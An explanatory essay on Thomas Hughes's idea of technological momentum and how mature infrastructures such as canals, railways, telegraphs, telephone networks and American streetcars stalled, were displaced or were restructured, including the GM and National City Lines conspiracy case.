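# Mature technical systems that stalled, declined or were taken apart

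## What is technological momentum, and what would count as losing it?

A large technical system is a network of equipment, firms, rules, skills and users that together deliver a service such as electricity or telephony. The American historian Thomas P. Hughes (1923–2014) held that such a system gains "technological momentum" as it matures, so that it tends to keep growing in its established direction and becomes hard to redirect. Yet some mature systems stopped growing or were taken apart during the twentieth century. American cities gave up their electric streetcars, US utilities stopped ordering nuclear power plants, and an antitrust settlement split the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones. Whether such cases count against Hughes depends on what he meant by momentum and on how one defines its loss beforehand.

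Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes electricity supply as a system whose interacting parts include turbines, dynamos, high-voltage grids, utility management, university departments of electrical engineering, investment banks, regulatory agencies and public opinion. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, add coal mines and households. They acknowledge that scholars have never agreed on a definition of a large technical system, and use four attributes: it is social as well as technical, it is big, someone coordinates it towards a goal, and its form varies from place to place. Mature systems also resist change. Hughes calls this resistance momentum, and uses the concept to explain where the resistance comes from.

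### How momentum builds

Hughes introduced the idea of technological momentum in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. During the First World War the firm BASF had mastered the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia under high pressure. When the war ended, its chemists and engineers needed a new use for their skills and equipment, and they turned to making gasoline from coal. IG Farben, the combine that absorbed BASF, built a plant for this at Leuna. The plant was producing 70,000 tons a year by late 1929 and 100,000 by 1931, but the depression had ruined the market. In December 1933 Farben signed a contract to supply the Nazi government. Prosecutors at Nuremberg later read that contract as evidence of conspiracy. Hughes did not rule out willing collaboration, but he gave weight to more ordinary motives. The firm wanted to keep Leuna open, and its technical staff wanted to go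 on using what they knew.

In *Networks of Power* (1983), his comparative history of electrification, Hughes shifted the idea of momentum from the technology to the whole system around it and spelled out the analogy with physics, where momentum is mass times velocity. The mass of a technical system is its machines, structures and organisations, its velocity is its rate of growth, and its direction is the goals of the people who run it. The analogy is useful for finding the separate places where somebody would lose money, skill or position if the system changed course, though nobody can multiply these quantities to measure a system's momentum.

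Equipment is the most obvious of them. A power station works for decades, and the money spent building it is a sunk cost, which can't be recovered. Its owner therefore compares the running cost of the old station with the full cost of a new one. Suppose the old station makes a unit of electricity for $30 in fuel and wages, and a better type would need $20 plus $25 to repay its construction. If the old type also cost $25 a unit to build, anyone starting from nothing would choose the new one, at $45 a unit instead of $55. But the existing owner keeps the old station, because running it costs $30 a unit and replacing it would cost $45.

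A profession grows up around the equipment. Universities teach its problems and engineers build careers on solving them, so a change of technology devalues what they know. *On Immovable Technologies* (2012) puts this emotional investment in careers alongside the material investment in factories. The profession also influences what gets invented. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the mid-1980s, Hughes separated conservative inventions, which correct a weak point in an existing system, from radical ones, which start a new system and are often rejected because they don't fit any existing business. He called the weak points "reverse salients", after the places where a military front lags behind the rest of the line. Large firms mostly want conservative inventions. One inventor he knew worked for a corporation that encouraged him to leave and paid for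 him to set up his own shop. The established system therefore keeps improving, while too few talented people work on its possible successors.

Capital also adds to momentum. In *American Genesis*, his 1989 history of American invention, Hughes described how the builders of the great systems drew in mines, factories, corporations, banks and brokerage houses, all of which then had a stake in continued revenue. Growth lowers costs too. The essay *Momentum* points out that a utility serving a wide area can combine customers who need power at different hours, and so keep its generators running for more of the day. Electricity distribution is a textbook natural monopoly for similar reasons. One firm can supply the market more cheaply than two or more could, because a second set of wires down the same street would add cost without serving anyone new.

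Where an industry was a natural monopoly, legislatures commonly gave one firm a territory and appointed a commission to supervise its prices. Such rules protect customers, but they are also written around the existing firm and its equipment, so a newcomer may have to get the law changed before it can sell anything.

Users come last and may be the hardest to move. They buy appliances, choose houses and form habits to suit the service. If the service connects people to one another, each user also gains as others join, which is called a network effect. A better telephone network is of little use to the first person who switches if it has no other subscribers. *Momentum* describes how private cars in the United States led to distant suburbs and the dismantling of public transport, until the dense cities that buses and trolleys had served well were no longer there to go back to. Economists use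 the term "lock-in" when switching costs, scale and mutual dependence keep a system in use even where a better alternative exists. Momentum is a broader term because it also covers a system's growth.

A system's resistance to change comes from people as well as equipment. Sovacool and colleagues argue that continuity takes constant work by those who benefit from the present arrangement and spend resources to protect it. In a passage that *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* (Zachary, 2014) quotes, Hughes similarly traced a system's mass especially to "organizations and people committed by various interests to the system". This matters because people can withdraw a commitment much faster than a power station wears out.

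### Momentum is not autonomy

A stronger claim than Hughes's is that technology has escaped human direction. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote in *The Technological Society* that technique had become autonomous and had made a world with its own laws, but in *The Technological System* he accepted that no technology can develop outside an economic, political and intellectual context. Hughes rejected the claim of autonomy in a 1987 essay, "The Evolution of Large Technological Systems", writing that systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum". He called the apparent autonomy of the power companies between the world wars deceptive.

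Hughes's favourite evidence was a comparison of Chicago with London early in the twentieth century. Several large stations supplied Chicago through a single system. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations, 10 frequencies and 24 distribution voltages, so a Londoner might toast bread with one kind of electricity and light an office with another. British physics and engineering were as good as anyone's, but laws passed by Parliament from 1882 onwards kept electricity supply within parish and county boundaries. The British valued their local governments and knew that a regional grid would outgrow them. Hughes concluded that political values had shaped the technology. The case is convincing, but it concerns a young industry. People may be able to choose a system's form at the start without being able to change it once the system is mature.

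Hughes dealt with this in his essay "Technological Momentum", in Merritt Roe Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), by making his claim depend on time. Society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, but this reverses as the system matures. His example was EBASCO, a holding company for American electric utilities in the 1920s. He argued that once it had grown powerful, only an event on the scale of the Great Depression could break it or change its course.

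Hughes named other things that could change the course of a mature system. Electric utilities slowed in the 1950s when they met technical problems they could not easily solve. *American Genesis* lists gasoline shortages, which changed the design of cars; the Three Mile Island accident, which set back nuclear power; and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which sidetracked the manned space programme. According to Zachary, Hughes also thought that the environmental movement and the opposition to nuclear power had ended a century of American enthusiasm for technology.

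The idea of momentum can become circular. If we judge whether a system had momentum only by whether it survived a shock, then momentum can't explain why it survived or failed. To avoid this, we need to say in advance what would count as losing momentum, which Hughes never did precisely.

### The phases of a system's life

Hughes divided the growth of a system into phases that overlap and need not follow a strict order:

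- Invention and development: an inventor or entrepreneur devises something new and finds engineers and financiers for it.
- Technology transfer: others carry it to new places and adapt it.
- Growth: the system extends its reach and makes fuller use of its capacity.
- Momentum: earlier decisions begin to close off alternatives.
- Style: the system takes on a character that reflects local geography, law and values, as in London and Chicago.

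The sequence stops at maturity. Sovacool and colleagues extend it by three phases, which they tell apart mainly by asking who controls the system.

In reconfiguration, the system adapts while control stays mostly with the same operators. They may link separate networks into a larger one, or drop customers who bring little profit, as British utilities did through high deposits and prepayment meters. They may also adopt a new technology themselves. When steam replaced sail in British shipping, the main shipping firms remained in charge.

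Contestation begins when somebody challenges that control. The challenge can be slow, as in South Africa, where a government programme that began in 2011 bought more than 5,000 megawatts of capacity from 77 independent power projects. Eskom, the state-owned electricity monopoly, resisted by delaying the purchase contracts. The challenge can also be sudden, as in Britain after a broken rail caused an accident at Hatfield on 17 October 2000. Inspectors found cracks at 1,850 sites within a week and at 3,400 by the end of November, and an institutional and financial restructuring of the railways followed.

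Stagnation and decline come when growth slows or erodes, the quality or volume of service falls, and the incumbents (the firms or agencies that run the established system) lose control of it. Many systems never reach this phase. Some cycle between contestation and reconfiguration, and Sovacool and colleagues judge that established systems rarely decline fully. They illustrate their scheme with historical cases chosen for the purpose and call for others to test it, so it is more useful for describing systems than for predicting what will happen to them. The scheme also has no separate phase for a system that a government removes on purpose, and they leave open how public policy might do that.

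### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

Four outcomes cover most of what can happen to a mature system that leaves its established path. In a stall, growth stops but the existing equipment keeps working. In a displacement, a rival technology takes over the service. In a phase-out, a technology or substance is deliberately removed by public decision, usually on a schedule. In a restructuring, ownership and control change but most of the equipment stays in use. Four measures distinguish these outcomes.

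| Outcome | New orders | Absolute use | Market share | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Fall to almost nothing | Holds up, often for decades | Holds, or slips as the market grows | Mostly the same firms |
| Displacement | Dry up as buyers choose the rival | Falls in the end | Falls as the rival's rises | Often moves to the rival's builders, though incumbents may convert |
| Phase-out | End by a legal deadline | Falls to zero or close to it | Falls with use | Government sets the terms; producers may survive on a substitute |
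| Restructuring | Continue | Continues, and may grow | The system keeps its share; a single firm may lose much of its own | Passes to new owners or rivals |

The pattern across the columns matters more than any single entry because the measures change at different speeds, and orders change first. In a fleet of 100 power stations with working lives of 40 years and evenly spread ages, 2.5 stations retire each year. If orders stop today, 75 are still running after ten years. If the owners extend every station's life to 60 years, none retires for the next 20 years. In Hughes's terms, the system has then lost its velocity but kept all its mass. Someone who looks only at orders will conclude that the system has lost its momentum, even though its output hasn't changed.

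Share and absolute use can move in opposite directions. Suppose people in a city make 100 million trips a year, 80 million of them by rail, and twenty years later make 300 million trips, 120 million of them by rail. Rail traffic has grown by half, but rail's share has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent. A system loses share whenever its market grows faster than it does, so a loss of share alone does not show that the system is shrinking. Sovacool and colleagues report that French railways carried over 70 per cent of goods moved by land in the 1920s and under 40 per cent by the 1970s. Those percentages could also describe a railway that carried more freight every decade, so the case for decline rests on the closed lines and lost users they also report. Their figures for British coal show an absolute fall in production, from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015, though they measure how much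 coal Britain mined, not how much it burned.

The measures also give different results at different levels of a system. A company can lose most of its market while the technology it sells spreads, and a fuel additive can vanish while people drive more than ever. It is therefore best to use "reversal" only when a system, or a level of it chosen in advance, loses its growth, equipment and users and does not recover them. Scholars dispute how many historical cases meet this definition.

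Restructuring is the outcome that depends most on law. Antitrust law forbids firms to agree to restrain competition, and forbids a firm to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting rivals out. Holding a monopoly is not in itself an offence in the United States. Many antitrust cases end without a verdict, in a consent decree, a court order that settles the case on terms both sides accept and that a judge can enforce. The most drastic term such an order can contain is divestiture, the separation of a company into independent firms. Divestiture changes who owns the parts of a system and who may decide what to do with them. The day after a telephone company is divided, its exchanges, cables and customers are all still where they were.

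## How do mature infrastructures usually end?

When an infrastructure disappears altogether, the usual explanation is that something better replaced it. Cars replaced horse carriages and steamships replaced sailing ships, and no legislature had to ban the old vehicles. Sovacool and colleagues name "substitution and transformation" as the mechanism behind all three of their cases of decline: French railways, American streetcars and British coal. If mature systems normally end this way, building a rival is a better way to end one than passing a law.

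Transport is the best test because its records go back furthest. In *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*, Grübler (1990) traced the growth and decline of canals, railways, roads and air routes in several countries over about 200 years. His evidence supports part of the claim, but governments matter more than the claim suggests.

### The substitution model

Grübler's main tool is a formula for how a new technology takes over a market from an old one. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed it and showed that it fitted data from a wide variety of substitutions. Let f be the newcomer's share of the market, so that the old technology has the remaining 1 − f. Then

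f/(1 − f) = exp(k(t − t₀))

where t is the year, t₀ is the year in which the newcomer reaches half the market, and k sets the speed. The left-hand side is the newcomer's share divided by the old technology's share, and in the model this ratio grows by the same percentage every year. The share itself follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest at the midpoint and slowly again near the end.

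Suppose a newcomer takes 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of a market. The ratio grows 81-fold, from 10/90 (1/9) to 90/10 (9). Dividing the natural logarithm of 81, about 4.394, by 30 gives a k of about 0.146 a year. Ten years after the midpoint the ratio is about 4.3, so the newcomer's share is 4.3/5.3, or 81 per cent. With the same k, the newcomer needs about 16 years to get from 1 to 10 per cent, so the owner of the old system may see little cause for alarm for more than a decade.

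The S-shape plausibly arises because people learn about a new technology largely from those who already use it. Adoption is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and again towards the end, when few people are left to persuade. The share f rises at a rate of kf(1 − f) a year, which is highest when f is one half. The formula has no separate term for a law, a subsidy or a strike, so the effect of any such event has to appear as a different k or as a departure from the curve.

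Grübler reports the time from 10 to 90 per cent instead of k. He also fits S-curves to the length of networks, which is harder because a railway network has no natural limit like the 100 per cent maximum for a market share, so he has to estimate the ceiling from the data as well.

### Canals, railways and roads

The English canal age began with the Duke of Bridgewater, who built a canal between 1759 and 1761 to carry coal from his mine at Worsley to Manchester. Other investors copied him, and canals at their best paid dividends of 70 per cent a year or more. By about 1850 England had some 5,630 km of man-made waterway.

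Canal companies had already dug more than 90 per cent of the network's eventual length by 1830, according to Grübler, who finds no break in the growth curve when railways appeared in the 1820s. Growth was therefore ending anyway, although historians generally blame the railways for the slowdown after 1830. The railways later removed any prospect of a revival. Railway companies either took over the existing canals or forced them to close, and nobody began a second wave of canal building.

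His figures for other networks show how differently they fared after their peaks.

| Network | Greatest length | Year of peak | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English canals | about 5,630 km | about 1850 | Closures and takeovers by railway companies |
| French canals | about 4,800 km | 1867 | Little change until the 1920s |
| US canals | 6,860 km | 1861 | More than 4,000 km closed by 1900 |
| British railways | 32,850 km | 1928 | 16,670 km left in 1986 |
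| US railways | 482,700 km | 1929 | About 200,000 km closed by 1986 |
| French railways | 42,600 km | 1933 | 34,640 km left in 1986 |

Railways in the Netherlands, Denmark, Belgium, Switzerland, Sweden, Greece and Italy all peaked between 1929 and 1940. These countries had very different governments, so no single national policy can explain the timing. Germany's railways were also declining by about 1930, and Grübler uses this to reject the common view that transport policy after the Second World War caused the decline. However, the Great Depression hit all these countries in the same decade as the car, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

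Vehicles changed much faster than networks. In Britain, motor buses took about 8 years to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of all buses, replacing horse-drawn ones. The same change took 16 years for private carriages and 22.5 for goods vehicles. Steam took about 55 years to replace sail in the world's merchant tonnage, and surfaced roads have taken about 80 years to displace railways in the combined length of American transport infrastructure.

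Cars also had the advantage that most of their roads already existed. In 1904 the United States had about 248,000 km of surfaced road and only 55,000 cars. Between 1920 and 1985 its total road network grew only from about 5 to 6.2 million km, while road builders surfaced nearly all of it. The car ended the horse's role in transport but gave the road a new use. Whether this counts as displacement or reconfiguration therefore depends on whether one looks at the horse or the road.

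Grübler thinks speed mattered more than price when new transport systems replaced old ones. People in very different societies spend roughly 1 to 1.5 hours a day travelling, so a faster vehicle lets them reach more places in the same time. Passengers, mail and valuable goods usually moved to the new system first, which left the old one with cheap, bulky freight. The old system lost its best-paying traffic but declined slowly. A canal, for example, can carry coal for decades after its last passenger has left.

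### Where governments come in

Competition from a rival technology does not alone determine how much of a network survives. Austrians bought cars as other Europeans did, yet their railway network stayed at about 6,000 km from 1919 until at least the late 1980s. Observers often attributed this to the railway union's political influence. On some lines, carrying a passenger cost more per kilometre than a taxi ride in Vienna. The Soviet Union doubled its railway network, from around 71,000 km in 1918 to 145,600 km in 1986. In France, railway closures almost stopped after 1980, when the state was investing in high-speed trains.

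Governments also helped the rivals arrive. American states funded canals and their successor, the railways, at the same time. Of the roughly $175 million the states owed in 1838, $60 million had gone into canals and $42 million into railways. British law once required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of a steam-driven road vehicle, and Grübler counts the end of that rule among the conditions for the spread of the car.

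Rival technologies and public decisions therefore both shaped how these infrastructures ended. In most of these cases, a rival gave users a reason to leave. Public decisions affected how soon the rival was ready and how much of the old network remained afterwards.

### The optical telegraph and the copper telephone line

The rival and the decision are especially hard to separate in the case of France's optical telegraph. Claude Chappe's first line opened between Paris and Lille in 1794. It was a chain of towers, each within sight of the next. Each had a pivoting beam on top, with a smaller arm at each end of the beam. An operator read the neighbouring tower's signal through a telescope and set his own beam and arms to match, to pass the message on. This was far quicker than a rider, but it didn't work in fog or at night. The state ran the network for its own messages and had a legal monopoly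 on telegraphy from 1837.

Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793–1855*, stresses that the means of providing a service may stay much the same for decades, or even centuries, until a breakthrough arrives with little warning. The electric telegraph was such a breakthrough, because it worked in the dark and needed no chain of watchmen. The telegraph administration made the change itself in the 1840s and 1850s. The monopoly covered electric lines too, so no outside firm used them to undercut the towers. The towers went out of use, but the organisation carried on and at first kept its code. Its early electric instruments had two needles that imitated the positions of Chappe's arms, so its operators could go on using signals they knew.

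Telephone companies are now replacing their own equipment in a similar way. Fibre and mobile networks can carry calls as well as data, and few companies want to maintain a second network just for voice. In 2024, BT postponed the shutdown of Britain's traditional telephone service from the end of 2025 to the end of January 2027. The copper lines are being retired more gradually, as fibre reaches each area. In the United States, AT&T said in late 2024 that it aimed to stop using copper across most of its territory by the end of 2029. The exception is California, where the regulator had refused earlier that year to release the company from its duty to offer basic service to everyone in its area.

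The customers who remain are often the hardest to move. Some elderly and disabled people in Britain wear alarm pendants that call for help over the telephone line, and BT delayed shutting down its old telephone network partly to give them more time. A copper line also carries power, so a simple telephone keeps working in a blackout, whereas a fibre connection needs a battery.

The substitution model helps to explain why such networks end with a deadline. Its curve is symmetrical, so if a newcomer takes 16 years to get from 1 to 10 per cent of the market, it takes another 16 to get from 90 to 99. Throughout those last 16 years, the old network's owner has to staff and repair exchanges for fewer and fewer customers. Most users can switch to the rival without being ordered to, but somebody usually has to decide what happens to the rest.

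### Do threatened technologies improve?

An established technology may improve when a rival appears, which would delay its replacement. Economists call this the "sailing ship effect". The name comes from the claim that shipbuilders responded to steam by making better sailing ships, such as the fast clippers of the nineteenth century. Sailing tonnage kept growing after steamships appeared, and sailing ships stayed in commercial use for about a hundred years. They kept the cargoes for which speed mattered least, including coal for steamships.

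Grübler accepts that sailing ships improved, but he doesn't find the "sailing ship effect" in the world figures, where the share of steam and motor ships in merchant tonnage rises along a smooth curve with its midpoint in 1894. The economist Sandro Mendonça disputes the effect even for sailing ships themselves.

It is hard to show that the rival caused the improvement. This would require evidence that shipbuilders improved their designs faster once steam had become a serious threat, and that they did so because of it. Growing trade and better materials would have given them reasons to build better ships anyway. Grübler's smooth curve doesn't settle the question either, because market shares depend on the difference between the two technologies. Steamships were improving too, so an improvement in sail might not show in the curve if steam improved more.

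### Additions and replacements

A more serious objection to using market shares comes from the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz and the sociologists Richard York and Shannon Bell, who argue that new energy sources have mostly added to old ones instead of replacing them. A chart of shares can make coal seem to give way to oil even while people burn more coal every year.

By Grübler's figures, railways' share of the combined length of American canals, railways, surfaced roads and air routes began to fall around 1870. But the railway network kept growing until 1929.

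The substitution model shows when to expect this. The old technology's share shrinks at a rate of kf a year, where f is the newcomer's share. If the whole market grows at a rate of g, use of the old technology rises as long as g is greater than kf. In the 30-year replacement described earlier, k is 0.146, so if the market grows by 3 per cent a year, use of the old technology peaks when the newcomer has about 21 per cent of the market. If the replacement takes 80 years, k is about 0.055 and the peak comes when the newcomer has 55 per cent. If the market grows faster than k, use of the old technology never falls, even though its share approaches zero.

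Competing technologies may also need each other. Robinson's *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change* warns that simple models of competition mislead, because technologies that support one another and develop together are probably as important as those that compete. For example, sailing ships carried coal for steamers, and American steam locomotives burned mainly wood until well into the 1870s. Railways also needed horses to bring goods and passengers to their stations.

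The objection doesn't apply everywhere. The number of horses and mules in American transport fell from nearly 4 million in 1910 to under 400,000 by the end of the 1930s, so the car did replace them. For railways, the answer depends on whether one looks at single countries or the whole world. Railways declined in Britain and other industrial countries, which closed many lines after 1930. But developing countries built about as many new ones, so the world's network stalled at roughly the same length for the next fifty years.

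### What a fitted curve can't show

A smooth curve can make a decline look inevitable when it may not be. British railways provide some of the best evidence that decline is inevitable. Grübler fitted a curve to their decline between 1928 and 1960, and it gave a fairly accurate figure for the network's length in 1986, even though closures ran well ahead of the curve in the 1960s and then almost stopped. This could mean that policy changed only the timing of closures. But a single match could be luck, and Austria's railways faced the same rival without shrinking much.

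Several curves can also fit the same past data but give different forecasts. Grübler fitted different S-curves to American railway data up to 1920. His logistic curves, which have the same shape as the substitution model, overestimated the network's eventual maximum by 2 to 11 per cent. A Gompertz curve, which rises quickly at first and levels off more slowly, overestimated it by 65 per cent. The two types fitted the earlier data about equally well, and anyone choosing between them today already knows which forecast was more accurate.

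Forecasting is a harder test of growth curves than fitting past data, and one forecast for the world's car fleet proved too low. Grübler fitted a curve to the fleet's growth after 1950 and got an almost perfect fit, with an R² of 0.9998 (a value of 1 would mean that the curve explained all the variation in the data). The curve levelled off at about 464 million cars around 2010, with a 90 per cent chance of a ceiling between 404 and 524 million. The fleet passed 524 million before 2010 and kept growing.

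Substitution curves also cover only replacements that succeeded. Steamships and cars are in the data, but airships, which failed to replace ocean liners, are not. Neither are water mains and sewers, which have no rival yet that could replace them. The data can therefore show how long a replacement takes once it is well under way, but not how often mature systems get replaced.

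## Why did American cities lose their streetcars?

Electric streetcars, which run on rails laid in the street and draw current from an overhead wire, arrived in American cities in 1888. By the First World War nearly every town of more than 10,000 people had them, but by 1970 only a handful of cities still did. Streetcars had already been in trouble for thirty years when a federal jury convicted General Motors (GM), the country's largest car maker, of a conspiracy involving transit companies in 1949. The conspiracy the jury found was narrower than the one many Americans believe in, in which GM bought up the streetcar companies and closed their lines to sell more cars and buses.

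### The course of the decline

In *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars*, Slater (1997) puts the peak of streetcar ridership in 1920. Track length had peaked in 1917, at about 45,000 miles including lines between towns, and then fell because companies could not find investors to fund more track. The ridership figures after 1929 in this table are rounded from the transit industry's statistics.

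| Year | Streetcar rides | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 13.8 billion | Almost every city with public transport still relied on streetcars |
| 1929 | 11.8 billion | 20 per cent of cities with public transport had only buses |
| 1937 | about 7 billion | 50 per cent had only buses, and 4 per cent only streetcars |
| 1945 | about 9.4 billion | Wartime rationing of gasoline and tyres had brought passengers back |
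| 1950 | about 3.9 billion | Buses carried more than twice as many people as streetcars |
| 1970 | about 0.2 billion | A handful of cities still ran streetcars |

Small cities gave up their streetcars first because track and wires cost about the same no matter how few people use them. Slater compares a line that runs a one-third-full car every 15 minutes with one that runs a full car every 3 minutes. The first line carries a fifteenth as many passengers, so its interest and depreciation cost 15 times as much per passenger.

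It is less clear where the first lost passengers went. Slater blames the bus, because combined bus and streetcar ridership kept rising until 1926. But many early buses ran on routes that had never had a streetcar, so their passengers may not have come from streetcars. Car ownership nearly tripled between 1920 and 1929, from 8.1 to 23.1 million. Bianco (1998) points out in *Kennedy, 60 Minutes, and Roger Rabbit* that the losses came outside the rush hour, as families began to use cars for shopping and leisure. These losses were particularly bad for the companies, which still had to own enough streetcars for the rush hour but earned less from them the rest of the day.

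### The financial squeeze

A streetcar company needed the city's permission, called a franchise, to lay track in the streets. Franchises commonly required a flat fare of five cents for a ride of any length. This did little harm while prices were steady, but consumer prices doubled between 1914 and 1920, halving the real value of a five-cent fare. A company that spent 4 cents on each ride in 1914 would have had 1 cent left over. If its costs doubled along with other prices, it would have lost 3 cents on each ride in 1920 unless the authorities let it charge more.

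Many authorities raised fares, but by less than the companies asked for. In October 1921 the Public Service Railway, which ran most of the streetcars in northern New Jersey, applied to raise its fare from 7 to 10 cents and got 8. The company had lost money every year since 1918, although it carried a record 362 million passengers in 1920. Slater counts falling real fares among the reasons ridership had grown, so they contributed to both the full streetcars and the companies' financial trouble. By one estimate, bankrupt companies owned half of the country's streetcar track in 1918.

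Franchises also required companies to pave part of the street, a duty dating from the days of horse-drawn cars. *Paving the Way for Buses* (Span, 2003) lists special franchise taxes and snow clearing as further costs. As motor traffic grew, streetcar companies were paying to maintain a road surface for their rivals. In 1923 the Los Angeles Board of Public Utilities estimated that track, paving, power and depreciation took 4 cents of every 5-cent fare. A company could avoid many of these costs by switching to buses, and it had most reason to switch when its rails wore out or the city ordered it to repave.

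The companies had more success against their first motor competitors. In 1914 car owners in Los Angeles began carrying passengers along the streetcar routes for a nickel, or "jitney" in the slang of the day. By 1915 there were about 62,000 licensed jitneys across the country, and some streetcar companies had lost half their passengers. The companies pressed local governments to regulate jitneys. Many cities made the drivers work a minimum number of hours and buy liability bonds, which often cost them a quarter to a half of their net earnings. Only about 6,000 jitneys were left by the end of 1916.

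No city was going to regulate private cars out of existence in the same way. Cars also slowed streetcars, which couldn't steer around a vehicle stopped on the track. Companies paid crews by the hour, so if traffic cut the average speed from 12 to 8 miles an hour, wages per mile rose by half.

By 1935 most American streetcars were at least 25 years old, and many franchises required companies to modernise. A committee of streetcar company presidents had just produced a fast, comfortable new model, the PCC car, which cost $14,000 to $15,000. A trolleybus, which takes power from overhead wires but needs no rails, cost $9,000 to $14,000, and a motor bus cost $1,000 to $10,000. Bianco argues that streetcars and trolleybuses lasted longer than motor buses, but that companies deep in debt had to choose whatever was cheapest to buy.

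### How a law about electricity put transit companies up for sale

Many streetcar companies belonged to electric utilities, which had a reason to keep them running. According to Span, a utility profited from the electricity it sold to its streetcar subsidiary and could use the subsidiary's losses to reduce its own taxes. GM's bus-making subsidiary, Yellow Truck & Coach, had little success persuading utilities to switch to buses in the early 1930s.

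Congress upset this arrangement in 1935 while trying to rein in electricity holding companies. A few of these companies controlled much of the country's electricity supply through layers of subsidiaries, and some had collapsed in the Depression, causing heavy losses for investors. The Public Utility Holding Company Act limited each of them to a single integrated utility system, plus any other business that federal regulators accepted as a necessary part of it. Streetcar lines often failed this test, and many utilities put them up for sale. Span gives 1938 as the deadline for selling, but regulators could only start enforcing the limit then, and sales continued through the 1940s.

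After it was sold, a streetcar company had to buy its electricity at full price and could no longer rely on a parent company to absorb its losses. E. Jay Quinby, a rail enthusiast who campaigned for streetcars in the 1940s, asked who had been behind the separation. Span suggests that researchers investigate whether GM influenced the Act, but he has no evidence that it did. The Act can't have started the decline, which had begun 15 years earlier. It removed owners who gained from electric transit, at a time when bus manufacturers were looking for streetcar companies to convert to buses.

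### National City Lines and the 1949 verdict

GM had already tried buying transit companies on a small scale. In 1932 Yellow set up a holding company with $300,000 of capital. It bought transit firms in Kalamazoo and Saginaw, Michigan, and in Springfield, Ohio, replaced their streetcars with buses, and handed the firms over to other owners. The American Transit Association, the industry's trade body, censured the venture, and GM wound it up.

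The much larger National City Lines, a holding company headed by E. Roy Fitzgerald, began buying local transit firms in 1936. Fitzgerald had started out running buses in Minnesota with his brother. Bianco, who draws on the court records, finds that the company's suppliers at first only lent it money and that GM did not invest directly until 1939, though Span says that GM formed the company. The other investors were Firestone, Phillips Petroleum, Standard Oil of California and the truck maker Mack. They paid more than the market price for their shares. In return, National City Lines agreed to buy fixed percentages of its new equipment and supplies from them, and to buy no new vehicles that ran on anything but gasoline. The parties later changed the contracts to allow diesel. As written, these terms ruled out new streetcars and trolleybuses even on routes where they would have been cheaper.

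National City Lines and its affiliates had 46 transit companies in 16 states by 1947. Span counts 62 companies in the group, of which 23 lost all their streetcars. The group also closed some of the lines in Baltimore, Los Angeles, Oakland, Philadelphia and St. Louis.

Nine companies and seven of their officers were indicted on 9 April 1947, according to Judge Lindley, who later heard the appeal. They faced two charges under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The jury acquitted them of conspiring to gain control of transit companies and shut out competing suppliers, but convicted them of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses and supplies to the companies in the National City Lines group. The court fined GM $5,000 and its treasurer $1. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 1951, and in 1955 the judge in a parallel civil case decided that no further remedy was necessary.

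Neither charge was about destroying streetcars. GM could have committed the second offence in a city that already had only buses, by keeping other bus makers out. So neither the conviction nor the acquittal shows whether GM wanted to get rid of electric transit.

### Snell and his critics

The larger accusation became famous in 1974, when the lawyer Bradford Snell testified to a Senate antitrust subcommittee whose staff he had joined. In his report, *American Ground Transport*, which the subcommittee printed with its hearings, Snell blamed GM and National City Lines for destroying more than 100 electric rail systems in 45 cities. He argued that GM knew people with good public transport would buy fewer cars, so it replaced streetcars with less attractive buses to drive passengers away. The economist David St. Clair, who broadly supported Snell, recognized that this theory works only if buses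 were inferior to streetcars, because better buses would have helped public transport compete with the car.

Slater, a Honolulu businessman who wrote against public transport subsidies, argues that buses had become the better vehicle. *Fortune* magazine reported in 1936 that a large bus cost about four-fifths as much to run as a streetcar. In 1949 San Francisco put the hourly cost at $4.50 for a bus and $7.11 for a streetcar, which made the bus 37 per cent cheaper. But streetcars could be bigger, and if the bus had 48 seats and the streetcar 60, the bus was only 21 per cent cheaper per seat. Slater also notes that ridership rose by 62 per cent in the first year after a GM affiliate converted ten New York routes to buses in 1936. Those were new buses replacing old streetcars, though, so the increase doesn't show how buses would have done against new PCC cars.

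Slater is more convincing on Snell's factual errors. Snell claimed that GM converted New York's whole streetcar network to buses, but Slater traces 43 routes in Manhattan and finds that only ten fit that claim. The others had always used buses, had lost their streetcars before the GM affiliate arrived, or belonged to companies unconnected with GM. In Los Angeles, National City Lines took over the city's local streetcars in the mid-1940s, but it never owned the Pacific Electric, the large regional network that Snell said GM had destroyed. A public authority closed the last Pacific Electric line in 1961 and the last local line in 1963.

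Bianco also rejects Snell's theory, but she disagrees with Slater about the bus. She thinks it was often inferior and that companies chose it because public policy had left them without money. Slater argues that regulation protected streetcars from competition, which delayed their replacement. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the same franchise could keep competitors out and also ruin the company it protected. Without these rules, companies would have switched to buses earlier in Slater's view, while on Bianco's account they might have had more money and kept more electric lines.

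New Jersey allowed far more competition than other states, so it offers a partial test of whether streetcars could have survived open competition. By 1922 it had 27 per cent of the country's buses and 3 per cent of its people. Buses competing with the Public Service Railway carried 78 million passengers in 1920 and about 200 million in 1923. Slater concludes that free competition would have replaced streetcars sooner. Yet by his own figures the railway's streetcars also gained passengers over those years, from 362 million to 400 million, so the buses were mostly adding to public transport there. The company then bought out most of its competitors and gradually converted its own lines to buses, which ended the test before the outcome was clear.

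The historian Robert Post joined the critics in 1998 with "The Myth Behind the Streetcar Revival" in *American Heritage*. He has since estimated that the alleged conspiracy reached only about 10 per cent of American transit systems. Snell had already answered an earlier critic in 1995. He argued that National City Lines was only one of GM's methods, and that Alfred Sloan, who became GM's president in 1923, had set up a unit in 1922 to replace electric railways. If so, GM's campaign began long before the purchases. But Snell would still have to show that transit companies would not have bought buses without this unit.

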